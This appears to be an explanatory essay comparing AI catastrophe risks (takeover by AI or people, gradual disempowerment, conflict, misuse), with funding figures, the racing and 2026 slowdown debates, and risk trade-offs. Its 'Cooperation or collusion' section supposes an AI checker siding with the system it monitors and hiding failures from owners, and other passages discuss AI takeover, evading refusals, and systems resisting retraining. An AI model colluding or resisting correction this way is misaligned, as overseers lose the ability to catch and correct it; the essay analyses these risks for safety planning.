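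General resilience helps in a catastrophe, whatever its cause. It includes power stations that engineers can run by hand, stockpiled food and hospitals with spare beds. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has prioritised biological and cyber resilience. It said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, but by 1 November it had not published a list of them, according to Manifund.

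### Defence in depth

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) groups safeguards by the stage at which they act. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive even if it does.

A catastrophe has to pass all three layers to cause extinction, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous outbreak has a 20% chance of starting, a 25% chance of then becoming global, and a 10% chance of killing everyone once it has. The risk of extinction is then 0.5%. The online entry *Defense in depth* explains that halving any one of these probabilities halves that risk, to 0.25%. A small improvement to a layer that already works well can therefore reduce the risk more than a larger improvement to another layer. In this example, taking five percentage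 points off the last probability halves the risk, while taking five points off the first lowers it only to 0.375%.

| Category | Prevention | Response | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by AI systems | Alignment, evaluations, safety cases | Control methods, shutting systems down | Little, if the systems control what people need |
| Takeover by people | Audits, shared access to strong systems | Whistleblowers, officials who refuse orders | Countries that remain free |
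| Gradual disempowerment | Roles reserved for humans | Noticing the loss and reversing it | Little, once people have lost their leverage |
| Conflict between AI systems | Surrogate goals, safe Pareto improvements | Ceasefires, cutting off the systems involved | Food and power that don't depend on AI |
| Amplification | DNA screening, limits on access | Vaccines, quarantine, incident channels | Food stocks, isolated communities |

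The scheme fits amplification best, because a virus doesn't target the weakest layer and remote communities offer real protection against it. An AI system trying to seize power might disable several layers at once, in which case multiplying their separate probabilities of failure would understate the risk. The question of how a catastrophe reaches everyone also suits extinction better than a permanent dictatorship, which could end humanity's prospects while leaving nearly everyone alive. Defence against takeover therefore has to rely more on prevention, and the preventive measures are less tested than vaccines and quarantine.

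### How money and people divide

Funders don't report their spending by these categories, but their figures give a rough picture. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million to $65 million and then to more than $150 million by September 2026. It has committed between five and seven times as much to AI safety as to biosecurity. Much of the AI money funds work on misaligned systems, but some supports work relevant to every category, such as $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

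Manifund's table of 13 funders, updated on 1 November 2026, lists expected 2026 AI safety donations totaling about $1.85 billion, 54% of it from Coefficient. Many of the numbers are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. Definitions also vary. Manifund puts Coefficient's 2025 total at $409 million, while Coefficient reports $351 million for a narrower set of work.

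Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, is the only funder in Manifund's profiles that names cooperation between advanced AI systems as a focus. It expects to donate up to $100 million in 2026, about 5% of the total, but it also funds work on misuse, AI welfare, democracy and animal welfare. Other funders may support research on conflict without listing it separately, so the category's share could be higher than 5%. Still, these figures suggest that conflict gets far less money than takeover by AI systems.

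Staffing is similarly uneven. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and only tens on many other AI risks. The organization knew of a few dozen people working on extreme concentration of power through AI. The only public round of grants it knew of in September 2025 was worth $4 million, though more money was available privately.

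### Ranking one category

80,000 Hours ranks problems by scale (how much harm they could do), neglectedness (how few people and how little money they attract) and solvability (how much extra effort would help). It rates takeover by people among the most pressing problems because the scale could be very large and so few people work on it, though it says nobody yet knows how solvable the problem is.

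Suppose takeover by people has a 3% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, takeover by AI systems has a 6% chance, and each doubling of the workforce on either risk reduces it by a tenth. These numbers are invented, but the workforce sizes used here, 40 people on takeover by people and 1,000 on takeover by AI systems, roughly follow 80,000 Hours' estimates. Ten more people working on takeover by people would increase that workforce by 25% and lower the risk by about 0.1 percentage points. The same ten working on takeover by AI systems would increase that workforce by 1% and lower the risk by about 0.009 points. On these assumptions, they would reduce risk about eleven times as much by working on takeover by people, even though it is the smaller risk.

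Almost all of that advantage comes from the estimate that a few dozen people work on concentration of power, which is uncertain. Judges, journalists and election monitors also work against it, though not with AI in mind. If 1,000 of them belonged in the count, the ten newcomers would lower the risk by only about 0.004 points, half as much as they would in alignment. The two workforces also overlap, since alignment researchers who develop audits for hidden goals help with both problems. The estimate may also be out of date, because funding has grown so much in 2026.

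The figure for solvability is a pure guess. If doubling the workforce cut the risk of takeover by people by 1% instead of 10%, ten more people would do about as much good in either field. More work could even increase the risk, because publicity about how a small group might seize power could give someone the idea. 80,000 Hours therefore advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now, and recommends direct work only for those well placed to help.

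## Measures that reduce one risk and raise another

Ranking risks one at a time is a poor guide to which measures to take when reducing one risk increases another. For example, a government that let only three companies run the strongest AI models would make AI-assisted pathogens less likely, but it would also give those companies the kind of exclusive access that helps a small group seize power. The table gives the likely effects of five measures if nothing else changes, based on judgement rather than measurement.

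| Measure | Takeover by AI systems | Takeover by people | Gradual disempowerment | Conflict between AI systems | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligning AI with its user's intent | Lower | Higher | Slightly higher, as people delegate more | Little change | Higher, unless the AI refuses harmful orders |
| Restricting strong models to a few holders | Lower | Higher | Little change | Lower | Lower |
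| Racing to be first | Higher | Higher at home, lower from the rival | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Slowing development | Lower | Lower, unless a hostile rival takes the lead | Lower | Lower, if both sides slow down | Lower |
| Teaching AI systems to cooperate | Higher, if they collude | Little change | Higher, if they stop needing people | Lower | Lower for war |

### Obedient AI and its users

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, describe a tension between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse in future AI systems that surpass people at nearly every mental task. A misaligned system might take control from humanity, but if the system does what its operators want, they could use it to dominate everyone else. Progress on alignment removes an obstacle to misuse, because a would-be dictator needs a system that will follow a plan through many steps, and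 one that kept pursuing its own goals would be useless.

Reducing the risk of AI takeover through alignment may not have to raise the risk of misuse. The danger is to people whose interests the system isn't aligned with, so a system aligned with everyone's interests would threaten nobody. Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned enough not to seize power but not obedient enough to carry out someone's long plot. Or it might be obedient enough to help a terrorist with one attack but unreliable enough to escape control later.

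Alignment can include training models to refuse harmful orders, and companies already train their models to be harmless as well as helpful and honest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that this helps, but point out that users keep finding prompts that get around the refusals, and that anyone able to retrain a model can remove them with a small amount of extra training. Alignment methods also work for any goal, including harmful ones. Bai and colleagues developed constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model supplies the feedback instead of people, and acknowledged that the method could make it "easier to train pernicious systems".

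Much of this evidence concerns chatbots from 2025 or earlier, and Casper considers the best safeguards of 2026 quite strong. But an AI company controls its own safeguards, so refusals protect better against misuse by terrorists than against misuse by the company's chief executive.

A very capable system that tried to resist misuse would probably succeed, according to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung. However, a system that could stop a dictator from retraining it could also stop engineers from correcting a mistake. One compromise is a system that refuses harmful orders but never interferes when people switch it off or retrain it. Its developers could still train the refusals away, so someone outside the company would have to monitor them.

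Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour research on AI control and on robustness, which keeps a system's behaviour stable when it receives unusual or hostile inputs. Neither is mainly a way to give a system new goals, so both should help misusers less than methods that are. Robustness can still do harm if the system's original goals were bad, because it makes them harder to change.

### Few holders or many

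Suppose, with invented numbers, that each organisation with an unrestricted copy of a powerful model has a 0.1% chance per year of someone using it to start a catastrophic pandemic. The chance of at least one such attack is about 1% a year with ten independent holders and about 63% with 1,000. One willing attacker is enough to start a pandemic, so each additional holder adds to the risk.

Increasing the number of holders of advanced AI can make a coup less likely, because the plotters lose their advantage if their opponents have comparable AI. A company with an exclusive model might overpower a government, but it probably could not if 999 others had similar models. Wider access therefore protects better against people seizing power than against people releasing a pathogen. It does little to prevent gradual disempowerment, since workers can lose their influence whether three companies or 1,000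 supply the AI that replaces them.

Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is the most complete way to spread access. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that independent researchers with little money can also use open weights to study safety. They are unsure whether releasing the weights of very powerful models does more good than harm. One reason for caution is that a company can relax a restriction later, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

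The trade-off between the two dangers is smaller if restricting a model only delays wide access to its abilities. Casper estimates that open-weight models are about six months behind the best restricted ones. If so, restriction gives defenders about six months to prepare for each new ability, and gives those who control the restricted models a lead of about six months. That lead might not be enough for a coup now, but it could be if AI took over AI research and made years of progress in six months.

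Anthropic keeps its own model weights private but says it has never advocated banning open ones, the blogger Simon Willison reported. It has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. A crackdown would help Anthropic protect its lead as well as its safeguards, which is a reason for someone else to judge what the limits should be.

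### Racing to be first

Supporters of racing believe that AI able to match the best humans at all mental work could arrive soon, and that the first state to control it could dominate the rest. If an authoritarian government controlled it first, that government might abolish free elections everywhere and never lose power. A democracy that stopped alone would still face that danger. Supporters add that racing would bring cures for diseases sooner, and that researchers can't learn to align such systems without powerful models to study and perhaps to help them.

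*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) accepts most of these assumptions for the sake of argument and still concludes that racing is against a state's own interests. It presents the choice as a game between two states. The numbers in this table show how good each outcome is for one state, and only their order matters.

| What happens | Value according to supporters of racing | Value according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
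|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 5 |
| It races and its rival doesn't | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It doesn't race and its rival does | 0 | 0 |

With the supporters' numbers, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The other numbers make copying the rival the best choice, so two states that trust each other can both hold back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower value to a race between both states because it makes several catastrophes more likely at once, including nuclear war, and solving alignment would prevent only some of them. A race also leaves less time for treaties and legislation. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of ability before stronger ones replace them. And finding that a model is unsafe does little good if its developer cannot stop without falling too far behind.

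They see less value in racing alone because a small lead may not be enough for domination. They suggest that a state might need to be at ability level 30 while its rival is at 15, rather than just one level behind. Leads are also hard to keep. Companies' security is generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale, and only level five would reliably stop a determined state from stealing a model. A state that feared being dominated could also sabotage its rival's data centres.

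Their conclusion depends heavily on raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, which they justify by the benefits of cooperation and possibly deterrence. If the value stayed at 3, racing would never be worse than holding back, and would be better whenever the rival raced. With their final numbers, holding back is better on average only if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the rival will also hold back. They decline to say what a state should do if its rival were certain to race, but argue that no rival is certain to, partly because one state's racing encourages the other to race.

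Their numbers may also favor racing too much. They mention in a footnote that human extinction could be much worse than domination by a rival. Anyone who thinks it is worse for both states to race than for the rival to win should want their own state to hold back even if the rival races. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether uncontrolled AI or a hostile government with controlled AI is worse.

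States could also deter each other from racing by threatening to sabotage any project that got too far ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about this proposal. It might give states more time, but if projects became too secure for hackers, the only credible threat left would be a missile strike. They consider cooperation that includes inspections safer.

### The 2026 debate on slowing down

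On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a short letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. More than 1,200 people signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter did not ask anyone to stop development. It argued that no single company or country can slow development alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

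In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Besides outside evaluators, he proposed that companies in democracies agree on common limits, with exemptions from competition law if necessary, and that governments seek agreements with China and others. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he wanted such agreements to deal with secret cheating, and thought a slower pace was worthwhile only if companies used the time for alignment, interpretability, testing and better day-to-day security.

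Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta's delay shows that a company can slow down by itself, but not that the least careful company will. President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown more broadly and vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

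Other critics questioned who would benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A leading company has an interest in a rule that keeps every company in its current position. This is a reason to distrust Anthropic as the rule's author, though the rule could still be good.

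Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asked how a slight lead in AI models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If a slight lead wouldn't bring domination, losing a few months to a slowdown would do little harm.

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, proposing five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, undergo independent tests that could lead a regulator to block a model, admit outside evaluators, and meet safety thresholds before going further. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable",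 partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Representative Greg Casar called instead for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to impose one.

Anthropic also slowed down on its own, postponing the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. For 14 days, it stopped using newly trained frontier models for research on their successors. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic reassigned more than 100 employees to alignment and security. The delay was partial because smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI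 system could become.

The effect of a delay depends on the size of the lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article, reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. If a 90-day wait delayed each generation by its full length and Chinese developers didn't wait, a six-month lead would disappear after two generations and a 12-month lead after four. The real loss would be smaller, because companies could continue other research during the wait. American companies could keep their lead through a single delay, but might lose it under a permanent rule that applied only to them.

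The same article quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who objected that rules for the largest laboratories would let them shut out newcomers, and that Amodei had not addressed how to control the officials who could block a model. A regulator with that power could prevent a reckless release, but a president who controlled the regulator could use the power against rivals and keep the strongest systems for the government. Requiring the regulator to publish reasons for its decisions and allowing appeals to independent courts would reduce this danger.

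The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asked Amodei whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every country joined. The answer matters because fear of China is an argument only against a unilateral pause. Someone who opposes even a universal pause must think AI's benefits are worth the remaining risk, or that developers can make it safe without stopping.

### Cooperation or collusion

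AI systems that bargain well are less likely to fight, but the same abilities could help them work together against people. Two systems that can inspect each other and make binding promises can settle a dispute between their owners, or agree to hide a failure from both owners. In Critch and Russell's production web scenario, AI systems cooperate successfully at people's expense.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one AI system checks another's work and catches 90% of its harmful actions. Suppose also that general training in cooperation creates a 20% chance that the checker sides with the other system and reports nothing. The share of harmful actions that go unnoticed would then rise from 10% to 28%. This increase could outweigh a large improvement in bargaining elsewhere.

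Developers could reduce this risk by using separate systems for negotiating and checking, training negotiators to find compromises and checkers to report what they find. Choosing a checker from another company would also make it less likely to share the goals and blind spots of the system it checks. But systems with different goals and owners have more reasons for conflict, so using systems from different companies suits checking better than bargaining.

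Two AI systems have fewer chances to collude if they negotiate in a language people can read and ask their owners to approve the result than if they settle everything in private. They would also be slower, and in a military crisis an owner might not accept the delay. Surrogate goals may offer a better tradeoff, because they don't require the systems to communicate secretly.

### When a trade-off is worth making

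Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI takeover and a 4% chance of one from misuse, which includes coups and attacks. No catastrophe counts under both headings. A measure that halves takeover risk and raises misuse risk by half changes these figures to 3% and 6%, so the total falls from 10% to 9%. If the starting figures were 2% and 8%, the same measure would change them to 1% and 12%, and the total would rise from 10% to 13%.

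Such a measure lowers the total only if takeover was the larger risk to begin with. More generally, if a measure removes a share *a* of takeover risk T and adds a share *b* to misuse risk M, it helps when

a × T > b × M

If the two sets of starting figures are equally likely, the expected total after the measure is 11%, the average of 9% and 13%, so the measure does harm on average. Adding tighter control over who can retrain the model could change that. If this held the rise in misuse to a tenth instead of a half, the totals would be 7.4% and 9.8%, an improvement in both cases.

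A weaker measure that cut each risk by a tenth would bring the total to 9% from either starting point. That would match the dramatic measure where it helps and be four points better where it does harm. Because forecasters disagree so much about how the risk divides, measures that lower several risks at once deserve more weight than their modest effects might suggest.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call these "uniform improvements". Their examples include risk assessments by outsiders with full access to a model, clear liability for harm, safety cases, and checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power. An assessor can look for hidden goals, secret loyalties and dangerous biological knowledge in the same model. None of these measures gives anybody a more obedient AI system. They probably do less against a sudden takeover than against misuse, because liability law won't constrain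 a system that is able and willing to overpower humanity.

But outside assessors may not see enough. In his comments on the November essay, thezvi says that companies have not given embedded evaluators full employee access, because they want to protect their intellectual property. He also worries that a company could satisfy the law with a risk report that contains little information.

An agreement by rival states to slow down together, with inspections, would help against the most categories of risk. It would give alignment researchers more time and institutions longer to adapt, and neither state would have to fear falling behind. A state that slowed down alone would gain some of the extra time but would still have that fear. The difficulty is verification. Inspectors can find a huge data centre fairly easily, but secret projects will become easier to hide as developers learn to train strong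 models with less computing power.

Protecting model weights from theft also looks useful under most estimates, since it keeps them away from terrorists and rival states. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument shows that it can also help a leading state or company get far enough ahead to dominate everyone else, because theft is one of the things that prevent this. Better security therefore makes outside checks on the leader more important.
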